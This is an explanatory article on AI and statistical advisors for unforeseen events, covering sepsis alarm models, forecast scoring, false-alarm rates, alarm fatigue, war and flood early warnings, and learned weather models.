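# AI as a real-time advisor on unforeseen events: what forecasting and decision-support systems can and cannot do

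## What anticipating an event means and how it is scored

An AI advisor is an AI system that gives a person a forecast, warning or recommendation and leaves the decision to them. Hospitals use such systems to identify patients who are getting worse, and weather services use them to predict the tracks of storms. Newer ones, built on the large language models behind chatbots, estimate the probabilities of election results, wars and price changes. People use these systems for events they might not foresee, and often have only minutes or hours to act on the advice.

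Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes one such moment. A few years ago, Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's electronic system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection for which early treatment matters. The charge nurse followed protocol and told Hart to get her into a room, take her vital signs and start intravenous fluids. Hart then saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone and warned that, because her kidneys were already struggling, so much fluid might collect in her lungs. The charge nurse pointed to the alert and repeated the instruction, but Hart refused. A doctor overheard the argument and ordered dopamine instead, which would raise her blood pressure without adding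 fluid.

This is Hart's own account, and the hospital would not comment on the case. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, has no date for the episode, so its entry, *Incident 1374* (2026), uses the article's date of 17 February 2026.

The flag on the screen was the second of three steps. A system like this first calculates a probability, or at least a risk score, for whether the patient has sepsis or will develop it soon. When the score crosses a threshold chosen in advance, the system issues an alarm. The alarm carries less information than the score, since a patient just over the threshold and a patient far over it trigger the same flag. A protocol or a person then turns the alarm into a recommended action, in this case fluids.

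Hart objected to giving the fluids. The woman may well have had sepsis. If so, the probability and the alarm were both sound, but the fluids were still a bad idea. The right response depended on a catheter that Hart could see. Ziad Obermeyer, a health-policy researcher at Berkeley, told the magazine that medical models mostly analyse electronic records, which leave out things like how a patient walks or answers questions.

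### Four kinds of unforeseen event

Events go unforeseen for different reasons, and a system that handles one kind well may be useless for another. Magnetic storms illustrate most of these reasons. They begin when the Sun throws off a burst of plasma, which reaches Earth a couple of days later and can drive electric currents through the ground and into power grids. Jeffrey Love, an adviser on geomagnetism at the US Geological Survey (USGS), reviewed the record of these storms at a National Academies workshop, whose proceedings were published as *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022).

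*Timing events* are events of a known kind for which only the date is unknown. In March 1989, for example, a magnetic storm brought down the whole Hydro-Québec power system, and statistical models estimate that a storm that size occurs about once in 44 years. To anticipate such an event, a forecaster needs a decent estimate of its rate from past cases and some sign that the risk is now above that rate. A burst of plasma from the Sun is one such sign, and grid operators often respond by adding generating capacity and preparing to reroute electricity.

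*Record-breaking events* also belong to a known kind, but exceed anything on record. The geomagnetic storm of September 1859 is often ranked as the most intense in recorded history, so a stronger one would have no precedent. Forecasters would have to extrapolate from physics or from a curve fitted to smaller storms, and the curve is least reliable for the most extreme storms. Statistical estimates class storms like those of 1859 and 1921 as 500-year events, yet these two struck 62 years apart. Two cases are too few to tell whether that was chance or the estimate is wrong. Damage is even harder to extrapolate, because the 1859 storm disrupted telegraphs, while a modern economy has far more that a storm could disrupt.

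*Out-of-place events* are of a known kind but occur in a place or setting where they have not occurred before. A self-driving car trained only on American roads faces this on its first day in Britain. The forecaster must work out which part of past experience still applies. For magnetic storms, Love's team calculates the electric field that a power grid would experience by passing the variation in the magnetic field through a filter that represents the local ground. For the 1989 storm, the model gave fields two to three orders of magnitude higher in the upper Midwest and along the Eastern Seaboard than in Michigan or most of the West. A survey of a region's ground is therefore a much better guide to its blackout risk than a count of past blackouts in another region.

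*Unlisted events* are those no one has named, so no one has estimated their rate. Spitz and Desbiey, in *The future of risk and insurability in the era of systemic disruption*, quote the economists John Kay and Mervyn King: "We often do not even know the kinds of things that might happen." Forecasters therefore need imagination, and planners need preparations that do not depend on the cause. At the same workshop, Nestor Alfonzo Santamaria of the OECD described how Britain, the Netherlands and Sweden have planned for consequences that many incidents share, such as the loss of utilities, transport or health care.

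In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" for cases where calculation or past statistics give the spread of outcomes across a group of similar instances, and "uncertainty" for situations so unusual that nobody can assemble such a group. He held that a measurable risk is "not in effect an uncertainty at all". An insurer that covers enough houses, for example, knows roughly how many will burn. Timing events mostly fall under risk, while record-breaking and out-of-place events lean towards uncertainty. For unlisted events, the relevant passage is Knight's remark that some occurrences are "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgment.

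Knight also noticed that people facing a single case express their guess as a probability and then regard it as they would any other probability. Similarly, a forecast of 4% on a screen looks the same whether it is based on ten thousand patients or on almost no evidence. Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, argue that the standard mathematics of machine learning leaves out unmeasurable uncertainty entirely.

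### Base rate, calibration, discrimination and lead time

A base rate is how often a kind of event happens in a given group of cases or period. One storm in 44 years is a base rate of about 2.3% a year. A forecaster who knows nothing else should start there, but the rate depends heavily on the group chosen. Sepsis, for example, is more common among elderly patients with very low blood pressure than among emergency department patients as a whole.

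An advisor is useful when its forecasts depart from the base rate at the right moments. It anticipates an event, in a testable sense, if it gives the event a distinctly higher probability beforehand than on occasions when the event does not follow, and does so early enough for someone to act.

Forecasts are calibrated when stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, checked 85 rain forecasts this way at the US Weather Bureau. When the forecasters had put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained half the time. When they had put it below 20%, it rained 7% of the time. They were badly overconfident in their highest forecasts, but it did rain more often when they gave it a higher chance.

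The second virtue is discrimination, the ability to tell cases that will happen from cases that will not. A forecaster can discriminate without being calibrated at all, a point from the 1980s that *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) discusses. For example, a system that gives a 3% chance of a storm on every day without one and 6% on every day with one separates the days perfectly, but both probabilities are wrong. Conversely, a forecaster who gives the base rate every day is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish days with storms from days without them.

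Lead time is the time between a warning and the event it warns of. American meteorologists use different terms for different lead times. According to the National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*, forecasters issue a "watch" when severe weather could develop within hours, and a "warning" once someone has spotted it or they think it is about to arrive.

An accurate signal can still come too late. UC Davis Health tried a chest sensor called BioButton, which tracked heart rate, temperature and breathing, and nurses heard that it could help detect hemorrhagic strokes early. Melissa Beebe, a nurse there, told Scientific American that in a stroke those signs change only after others, such as slurred speech or difficulty waking the patient. The hospital decided against the device because it saw no clear advantage in its alerts over existing monitoring.

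Early warnings also need someone to act on them. The American Medical Association reports on a study of TREWS, a system that detected possible sepsis hours earlier, on average, than traditional methods. When clinicians confirmed an alert within three hours, the median time to the first antibiotic order was nearly two hours shorter than when they dismissed it, left it unanswered or confirmed it later. The study adjusted for how ill the patients were, but clinicians chose which alerts to confirm, so some of the difference may be because the cases they confirmed promptly were more obvious to begin with.

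Issuing warnings quickly also makes false alerts more likely. On 4 December 2025 ShakeAlert, the USGS's earthquake warning system, generated an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, and phones received it, but there had been no earthquake. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) attributes the alert to misinterpreted data from five seismometers: three had communication faults, one had malfunctioned and one had picked up local noise in a built-up area. ShakeAlert's operations lead told KQED that the system had never before delivered a wholly false alert of this kind. Waiting for data from more stations would make such errors rarer but would use up the few seconds that make the warning useful.

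### The Brier score and the 1% problem

Brier's lasting contribution was a single number for the quality of a set of probabilities. Write *p* for the stated probability and *o* for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score over *n* forecasts is then

BS = (1/*n*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Brier's original version adds the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so its scores are twice as large. In his worked example, ten rain forecasts score 0.095 on today's scale, compared with 0.21 for forecasting the base rate of 30% every time.

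Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Suppose an event has probability *q* and the forecaster states *p*. The average penalty is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which equals (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when *p* equals *q*, so exaggerating or hedging increases the average penalty. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. The second term, *q*(1 − *q*), is the same whatever the forecaster states, and it is tiny for rare events.

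An advisor can score well on rare events without anticipating any of them. Suppose an event happens on 1% of days and an advisor forecasts 1% every day. On 99 days in 100, the squared-error penalty is 0.01², or 0.0001. On the remaining day it is 0.99², or 0.9801. The average is 0.0099, compared with 0.25 for someone who always answers 50%. The advisor is also perfectly calibrated, even though its forecast is no higher before an event than on any other day.

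The table compares this advisor with three others over 1,000 days on which the event happens ten times.

| Forecast | Events marked out in advance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 1% every day | 0 of 10 | 0.0099 |
| 0% every day | 0 of 10 | 0.0100 |
| 50% on 50 days that include all ten events, 0% otherwise | 10 of 10 | 0.0125 |
| 20% on the same 50 days, 0% otherwise | 10 of 10 | 0.0080 |

Every event falls on one of the few days when the second advisor forecasts 50%, but that advisor still gets the worst score of the four because the event happens on only one in five of those days. An emergency service would rather have that list of days than a constant 1% forecast. Forecasting 20% on those days instead would fix the score without adding any information about which days are dangerous.

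A common refinement is the Brier skill score, which is one minus the ratio of the advisor's Brier score to that of the base-rate forecast. Wilson's *Verification of probability and ensemble forecasts* lists the Brier score as a measure of accuracy and the skill score as a measure of skill. The constant 1% forecast now gets zero, which is fair. The 20% advisor gets 0.19 and the 50% advisor gets −0.26, so the skill score still penalizes a fault that simple rescaling would fix, and discrimination needs a separate measure.

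### Judging forecasts of rare events

In 1884 John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps began twice-daily tornado forecasts for eighteen regions east of the Rocky Mountains. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts that Finley reported more than 95% of them correct. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather-research centre, gives the full counts, which show that 96.6% of 2,803 forecasts were right. A critic pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time.

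Finley nonetheless predicted some tornadoes, which a constant forecast of "no tornado" could not do. Tornadoes occurred in 51 cases and he predicted 28 of them, a hit rate of 55%. Of his 100 tornado forecasts, 72 were wrong, a false alarm ratio of 72%. The threat score leaves out the thousands of easy "no tornado" successes. It divides the 28 hits by the 123 cases in which a tornado was either forecast or observed, which gives 23%. By these measures, his ability was real but modest. The Army ended the programme in 1887 because it believed the predictions would eventually do more harm than the tornadoes.

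The hit rate is inadequate on its own because it counts only the occasions when the event happened, so a forecaster who predicted a tornado every day would score 100%. When people judge forecasts only after catastrophes, always predicting catastrophe becomes a good strategy, a general problem that Lerch and colleagues call the forecaster's dilemma.

Their simulation shows this effect. A well-informed forecaster gives the best available estimate in each of 10,000 cases, and an "extremist" with the same information adds 2.5 to each estimate. Across all cases, the informed forecaster's mean squared error is 0.67, compared with 6.96 for the extremist. But on the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist does better, with an error of 1.61 compared with 2.12. Courts and newspapers tend to look at those cases. After the L'Aquila earthquake killed 309 people in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists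 and a government official of manslaughter over the lack of a warning. The scientists did not win their acquittal until 2015.

One defence is to sort cases by the forecast rather than the outcome, as Brier did with his rain forecasts. Another is to weight the score. For a quantity such as wind speed, an evaluator can compute a Brier score at every threshold and give the dangerous thresholds more weight. Calm days still count towards the total, so false alarms still worsen the score. Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious equivalent for single-number forecasts, but *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) supplies one.

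Weights cannot make up for cases that the record lacks. A record-breaking event has no past instance of the same size to score, and nobody has posed a question about an unlisted event. Even with plenty of data, a good average score can hide failure at the moments that matter. Madhav Marathe of the University of Virginia told the National Academies workshop that his team's Covid-19 forecasts, made up to four weeks ahead, had done reasonably well, but that his model and others struggled when cases suddenly rose. One of the team's forecasts had infections peaking between October and December 2021, and that had started to happen when the Omicron variant appeared.

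Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model learned from and the conditions in which people use it. When it occurs, a good score on past cases no longer reliably predicts how well the model will do on new ones.

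## How alarm systems turn a risk score into a warning

An alarm system raises a flag, like the one Adam Hart disputed in Nevada, when a risk score crosses a threshold. To produce the score, the system reduces a stream of records or sensor readings to features, the quantities its model uses. The model combines these features into a single number.

Hundreds of American hospitals have used the Epic Sepsis Model, which the medical-records company Epic Systems released in 2018 and replaced with a second version in 2022. Version 2 uses 66 features, selected from 900 candidates, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026). *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* lists the patient's age, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, medication and nurses' assessments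 among them.

Version 1 is a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a risk. Version 2 uses a series of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier trees. With trees, the effect of one feature can depend on another, so a fast heart rate can raise the predicted risk more when blood pressure is low. A logistic regression can do this only if its designers add the combination by hand.

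Every 15 minutes the model gives each patient a new score from 0 to 100. A higher score means a higher risk, but the score is not a probability, so a score of 30 does not necessarily mean a 30% chance of sepsis. Epic suggested a threshold of 25 for first trials and left the final choice to each hospital system. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, calculated the threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each of four health systems. It was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many of the cases that a threshold of 14 would catch.

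### Why most alarms for a rare event are false

Suppose 1 patient in 1,000 has a condition, and an alarm goes off for 90% of patients who have it and 5% of those who do not. Among 100,000 patients, 100 have the condition, and the alarm goes off for 90 of them. It also goes off for 4,995 of the 99,900 patients who do not have it. Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms, or 1.8%, are correct.

In general, write *b* for the base rate, *s* for the share of events that the alarm catches (its sensitivity) and *f* for the share of non-events that set it off. Then

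share of alarms that are true = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Clinicians call this share the positive predictive value. The table keeps *s* at 90% and *f* at 5% and changes only the base rate.

| Base rate | True alarms per 100,000 patients | False alarms per 100,000 patients | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% |
| 1 in 100 | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
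| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | about 5,000 | 0.2% |

Catching more of the events barely raises the share of alarms that are correct. With a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and a false-positive rate of 5%, a system that caught every case would still be right in less than 2% of its alarms. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.09%, or about one false alarm for every 1,100 patients without the condition.

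Real sepsis data follow the formula closely. Tuttle and colleagues ran version 2 on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals without showing staff the alerts. Sepsis developed in 3.3% of the stays. At a threshold of 25, the model caught 62% of these cases and wrongly flagged 12.4% of the other stays. About 14.5% of the flagged stays therefore involved sepsis, or about six false alarms for every true one.

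That calculation counts each stay once, but the model rescores patients every 15 minutes. The team also assessed the stays hour by hour, using the highest score from the previous two hours. Sepsis followed within eight hours of only 4% of these alarms, which means 24 false alarms for each true one.

The model's discrimination also looked much worse when the team counted hourly predictions instead of stays. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen case with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC was 0.86 for stays and 0.62 for hourly predictions.

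Some of that gap comes from a bias in the per-stay method. For patients who developed sepsis, it used the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignored any false alarms earlier in the stay. For everyone else it used the highest score of the whole stay, but half of those stays lasted less than five hours, so the model had little time to raise a false alarm. The hourly method is closer to what a nurse experiences, but it also has an arbitrary cutoff, so an alarm nine hours before sepsis counts as false even if a doctor would have found it useful.

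### When a doubtful alarm is worth obeying

An alarm that is wrong 98 times in 100 can still be worth obeying. Let *C* be the cost of acting and *L* the loss that acting would prevent if the event is really on its way. Someone who acts pays *C* for certain and, if the event has probability *p*, avoids an average loss of *p* × *L*. Acting pays on average when

*p* > *C* / *L*

Under what meteorologists call the cost-loss rule, a farmer who can cover a crop for $100, and would otherwise lose $10,000 of it to frost, should cover it whenever the chance of frost is above 1%.

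The alarm from the worked example passes the same test, since 1.8% is more than 1%. If each response costs 1 unit and each caught case saves 100, answering all 5,085 alarms costs 5,085 units and saves 9,000. Responding to all 100,000 patients would cost 100,000 units and save only 10,000. The alarm is useful because it cuts the number of people who need attention by about 95% while still catching most of the real cases. But if each caught case saved only 20 units, the ratio would be 5%, and the hospital would spend 5,085 units to save 1,800.

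*L* includes only the loss that acting can prevent. If the treatment works half the time, the required probability doubles to 2%, and the same alarm is just below it. Lead time matters because less of the loss can be prevented after a late alarm. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour of delay in sepsis treatment to a 4% increase in mortality.

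The time and risk involved in responding to an alarm depend on which action it is supposed to prompt. Having a nurse look at the patient takes a few minutes, so even a very doubtful alarm can justify it. Intravenous fluids carry a medical risk, which was high for Hart's patient, so the same alarm could justify examining her but not giving her fluids.

The 1.8% is an average over everyone the alarm flags, and patients who only just cross the threshold have a lower probability, perhaps below 1%. A hospital should therefore set the threshold at the score where a patient's probability is *C*/*L*. It can't read that probability off Epic's 0–100 scale, so it has to check its own records for how often patients with a given score went on to develop sepsis.

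### What the sepsis alarms have achieved

Version 1 of the Epic model performed poorly in tests by several outside teams, including one in 2021 led by Andrew Wong, who also led the 2026 study. They found that it was bad at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it, and that it was poorly calibrated. Tuttle and colleagues report AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in such tests, so at its worst the model did no better than guessing. One likely fault was its use of antibiotic orders as a feature. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so part of the score reflected that suspicion.

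Wong and colleagues compared the two versions on the same 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, with thresholds set so that each version caught 60% of sepsis cases. Depending on the health system, 7% to 14% of the encounters flagged by version 1 were true cases, compared with 13% to 26% for version 2. That is a large improvement, but even at the best site nearly three in four flags were false. Based on the study's figures, version 2 flagged roughly 5% of encounters at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 19% at Michigan.

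The true alarms often came early enough to be useful. At Emory, half of them came at least 1.9 hours before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and at Oregon Health & Science University, at least 10.3 hours before. The team also compared the alarms with the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture. The median alarm came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that sign. However, staff could see these alerts, and an alert may prompt the orders that later count as evidence of sepsis, which would make the model's performance look better than it is. The Boston test avoided this problem by hiding the alerts, and its 14.5% is near the bottom of the range that Wong and colleagues found.

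The study's 60% figure also leaves out patients who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour, before they had a blood count, because Version 2 is unreliable in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan and included people who were already very ill when they arrived. Catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching about 42% of the total.

Differences between the hospitals probably explain much of the spread in results. The model did best where a larger share of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, and worst at the large specialist centres, whose patients have more complicated illnesses and often develop sepsis after days in hospital. All four hospital systems had tuned the model on their own past patients before switching it on, so a hospital that skips this step can't assume it will get similar results.

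According to Epic, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 by August 2025, while more than 100 organizations still used version 1.

These figures don't measure whether the alarms save lives, and Wong and colleagues did not design their study to test this. They rate version 2 as less accurate than the published results for TREWS, a rival sepsis system, but the comparison is loose because the figures come from different hospitals and patients. Faster treatment with TREWS was also associated with clinicians promptly confirming its alerts, which a measure such as AUC does not capture.

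### How repeated false alarms wear down the response

The cost-loss rule treats each alarm as though it were the only one, but in a hospital the same few nurses answer all of them, and every false alarm takes time from other patients. If 1.8% of alarms are true, a nurse has about a 40% chance of answering 50 in a row without meeting a real case. To that nurse the system looks broken, even though it may be working as designed. Staff who keep answering false alarms learn to respond more slowly or stop responding, which clinicians call alarm fatigue.

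Fatigue can change which threshold is best. In the earlier example, each response subtracts 1 unit from the net gain and each caught case adds 100, and the gain is 3,915 units if staff answer every alarm. A stricter threshold might catch only 45 of the 100 cases but set off just 999 false alarms, for a gain of 3,456 units if staff answer every alarm. But if staff answer 60% of alarms under the looser threshold and 90% under the stricter one, the gains become 2,349 and 3,110 units, and the stricter threshold is better. These response rates are invented, and a hospital would need to measure its own before choosing.

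Neither of the 2026 studies measured alert fatigue. Wong and colleagues measured workload, and counted between 21 and 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours, or between 24 and 69 for each one followed by sepsis within four hours. Tuttle and colleagues think a ward probably could not sustain 24 false alarms for each true one. That is a reasonable guess, but their study could not test it because staff never saw the alerts.

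Many hospitals mute a patient's alarm for some hours after it goes off. Wong and colleagues recommend this and found that an eight-hour mute greatly reduced the number of alerts, although most of the remaining ones were still false. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the hourly AUC dropped from 0.62 to 0.53, close to guessing. Patients who later developed sepsis had often set off an early alarm, which silenced the system during the hours when a warning mattered most. Their test gives no credit for an alarm more than eight hours ahead, so it may overstate the harm. Still, hospitals that mute alarms should check which ones they are losing.

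A quick second check of flagged patients is probably a better remedy. Wong and colleagues suggest bedside screening by a nurse or a brief team discussion. Suppose the nurse keeps 90% of the true cases and dismisses 90% of the false ones, and that the nurse's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. The 5,085 alarms in the example then shrink to 81 true cases and about 500 false ones, raising the share of true cases from 1.8% to 14%. The check fails if the nurse simply accepts every alarm, a habit known as automation bias.

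### Why new wars are harder to predict than continuing ones

Governments and aid agencies also want alarms for wars, but a system can look very accurate while missing what its users most need to know. Suppose 30 of 190 countries are at war this month. Next month, 28 of those wars continue, two have ended and one new war has begun. A forecaster who simply copies this month's list gets 187 countries right, or 98%, and correctly names 28 of the 29 wars, but misses the new war, the only one users didn't already know about.

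During a war, analysts have plenty of evidence for forecasting the next month, including recent deaths, army movements and the progress of peace talks. Before a new war, much of their evidence is slow-moving, such as poverty, weak government or a history of conflict. These conditions help identify countries at risk, but they hardly change from month to month, so they are little help in predicting when fighting will start. Troop movements are a better guide to timing, but they may be a bluff, and the final decision may lie with a few people who have strong reasons to hide it.

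The low base rate makes this worse. In the imagined month, one of the 160 countries at peace goes to war. An alarm that caught 90% of such cases, with a 5% false positive rate, would average about eight false alarms and 0.9 true ones a month, so about 10% of its alarms would be true. Real systems would struggle to match that, because they have few new wars to learn from. A new war is a timing event in a country that has fought before, but it is closer to an out-of-place event in a country with a long peace behind it, where forecasters have to rely on evidence from other countries that may not resemble it.

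A fair test of how well a system forecasts new wars scores only countries that were at peace at the time of the forecast, and compares the result with the base rate for new wars. Including continuing wars can hide any failure to predict new ones. Even a 10% chance of war could justify moving food stocks closer to a border, because that costs little if the war never comes, but evacuating an embassy would need much stronger evidence.

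### The Trishuli flood of August 2026

River gauge alarms follow the same steps with a much simpler score, usually the water level. On 26 August 2026, part of a glacier collapsed near Nepal's border with Tibet and sent water, mud and rock down the Bhotekoshi and Trishuli rivers. According to UNDP's *Nepal floods hit vulnerable communities* (2026), Nepal had reported over 1,000 people dead and over 4,000 missing by 1 September.

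An opinion article in Down To Earth blamed the design of the gauges. It argued that the last one left standing recorded 6.57 metres, below the alarm level of 7.3 metres, because it measured the water's height, not how fast it was rising. Onlinekhabar's *Technical report details Bhotekoshi flood's journey from Tibet to Devghat* and DC's *How the Bhotekoshi flood unfolded over 10 hours* (2026) confirm the first figure. Both give a peak of 6.57 metres at 4pm, from a technical report by Nepal's Flood Forecasting Division. The 7.3-metre level appears in Nepali Times' *Nepal disaster was a warning to fix its early-warning system*, an analysis by the water-policy expert Devesh Belbase.

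The explanation is less well supported than the numbers. The flood had lost most of its height by the time it reached the gauge at Devghat, 170 kilometres downstream on the Narayani river. Belbase notes that a flow of that size comes once every two or three years. Saswata Sanyal, a specialist at the mountain research centre ICIMOD, also described the level there as routine in Prothom Alo's *Budhi Gandaki flood poses no direct threat to Bangladesh*. A height alarm at Devghat was therefore unlikely to go off. DC reports that the forecasters had expected about 8 metres there and had urged people along the river to move.

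The river gauges upstream, where people were dying, failed during the flood. The Syabrubesi station stopped transmitting at 8:50am, after a last reading of 1.62 metres against a warning level of 6 metres. Betrawati stopped at 9:20am after a reading of 3.55 metres, also below its warning level. A government assessment described in National Herald's *Nepal lost critical flood-monitoring stations in Bhote Koshi disaster* estimates that the flood covered the 22 kilometres from its source to the border in about seven minutes. It destroyed four stations in all, the first of them before they could transmit any rise in the water level.

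Belbase wants a second trigger that fires when a river rises abnormally fast. It would be cheap to add because the gauges already take a reading every ten minutes, and at Malekhu the river rose almost 4 metres between two readings. Belbase estimates that in this flood the trigger would have sounded at Malekhu shortly before 11:30am, more than two hours after officials sent the first text message warnings at 9:15am, and at Devghat in the middle of the afternoon. It might still help in another flood.

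Sanyal makes the same objection about speed, since the water in these valleys can rise faster than a sensor can send its data. He would also have the system raise an alarm when a station goes silent or the water level suddenly drops, because a drop may mean that a landslide has blocked the river upstream. This rule suits the August flood much better. But silent stations will also cause false alarms, because sensors lose power or signal for ordinary reasons. Communication faults contributed to ShakeAlert's false earthquake alert in Nevada. Forecasters could require a second sign before sending a public warning. They had one in August, when instruments recorded the shaking from the collapse at 8:37am, but it looked like an ordinary earthquake at first. Carbon Brief's *What can – and cannot – be said about global warming's role in the 2026 Himalayan floods* reports that the US Geological Survey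 identified the cause only later that day.

The authorities learned of the flood by telephone rather than from the gauges. The district office in Rasuwa and an observer at Betrawati reported it at around 9am, and within about 15 minutes the authorities had sent 679,295 text messages. The senior hydrologist Binod Parajuli, quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Nepal Floods* (2026), said that the service had failed to alert people in Rasuwa but that timely warnings downstream may have saved hundreds of lives.

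At 8am that day, the daily flood bulletin had listed Rasuwa among the districts at high risk of flash floods. The bulletin forecast the effects of rain and did not mention a glacier, so it was right by luck, though a simple count of hits would record it as a success. It also listed 30 districts at some level of risk, which Belbase calls an ordinary number for a monsoon morning. He says many people took such warnings as a matter of course, though he gives no measurements of how they responded. He also points out that Nepal had never written down what each official should do at each warning level, which could be fixed.

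*Early warning of complex climate risk with integrated artificial intelligence* (Reichstein, Benson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the weather services' forecasts and warnings for Germany's Ahr valley in 2021 were correct and on time, but nobody anticipated what the rain would do there. Some services now forecast the damage as well as the weather. Early studies suggest that this makes little difference, because people still aren't told what to do.

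The final steps took a long time in Nepal's next flood. On 11 October 2026, a flood came down the Budhi Gandaki, another Himalayan river, and residents began warning each other at about 4:45am. The local police issued the first official warning at 5:30am, reports reached the national agencies at around 6am, and the mass text messages went out at 6:40am. The nearest automatic gauge was 65 kilometres downstream of the source, so forecasters had to rely on what people told them. Sanyal attributes the delay to verifying the reports and passing them to someone authorised to issue an alert, partly because the government did not want to send a false one.

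## How AI weather models work and what they do with record-breaking events

River gauges and telephone calls give people downstream a few minutes or hours of warning, but weather forecasts can give them days. For more than half a century, those forecasts came from computer models that solve the equations of atmospheric motion. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 73 studies, reports that improvements to these models added roughly a day of useful lead time per decade. Since 2022, developers have built models that learn from past weather instead, and these now match or beat the older models on most standard scores. Their results on extremes are more mixed, and the hardest question is how they handle weather more severe than anything in their training data.

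### How a learned model makes a forecast

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and gives each cell a temperature, pressure, humidity and wind. It uses equations for how air, heat and moisture move to calculate the state of every cell a few minutes later, and repeats this until the end of the forecast. It uses simplified formulas for clouds and other processes smaller than a cell, and these are a major source of error.

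A learned model replaces the equations with a neural network, a function with millions of adjustable numbers. It is usually trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of global weather over several decades. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) made ERA5 by feeding old observations into a physics-based model, which filled in the places and times that nobody had measured. A network trained on ERA5 therefore learns some of its physics from that model's output.

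During training, the network receives the state of the atmosphere at one moment, say noon on a day in 1995, and predicts the state six hours later. A loss function measures how far the prediction is from ERA5's state for 6pm, and the training program adjusts the network's numbers slightly to reduce the gap. It does this over and over with examples from about 40 years. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, write the result as

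*x*(*t* + Δ*t*) = *N*(*x*(*t*))

where *x* is the state of the atmosphere, *N* is the trained network and Δ*t* is usually between 6 and 24 hours.

To make a forecast, the network starts from an estimate of the current weather, which usually still comes from a physics-based system that combines the latest observations. It predicts the next state, uses that prediction as its next input, and repeats the process. A ten-day forecast in six-hour steps takes 40 rounds, and any error in one round carries over into the next. Each round is fast. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) produced a 15-day forecast on a graphics processor in about a minute with FourCastNet 3 and in about half an hour with Google DeepMind's GenCast.

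This works surprisingly well. In a physics-based model, a tiny change in the starting state grows by orders of magnitude within a day or two, because errors in small eddies spread to larger ones. This is the butterfly effect, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that learned models lack it. They attribute this to the training data, which leave out the smallest and fastest motions. A network can learn how those motions usually affect the large-scale weather without reproducing the errors they cause.

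Their evidence includes Pangu-Weather, a model made up of four separate networks with different time steps. The 24-hour network gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and the one-hour network for only 2.0 days, even though the one-hour network's errors grew much more like those of a physics-based model. The one-hour network runs 24 times as often, so errors can build up over more steps, but the team saw a similar decline in a simplified mathematical system when they added the small-scale variables to the training data.

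### Why forecasters want an ensemble

Hurricane forecasters note that a single model may show a storm heading for one coast in its morning run and another in its evening run. An ensemble shows how uncertain the forecast is. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble runs 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states, and if ten of them show a cyclone coming ashore, the estimated probability of landfall is 20%.

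A deterministic AI model, which gives one forecast for each starting state, can produce an ensemble if it is run from several slightly different starting states. In *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the starting states of three such models. Simple noise worked about as well as elaborate methods for finding the fastest-growing errors. None of these ensembles was as good as ECMWF's physics-based ensemble or an AI model designed to give probabilities.

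GenCast and FGN, both from Google DeepMind, are two models of that kind. GenCast begins each 12-hour step with random noise and refines it into a plausible next state of the atmosphere, so different noise gives a different forecast. FGN combines four separately trained networks and adds random variation within each.

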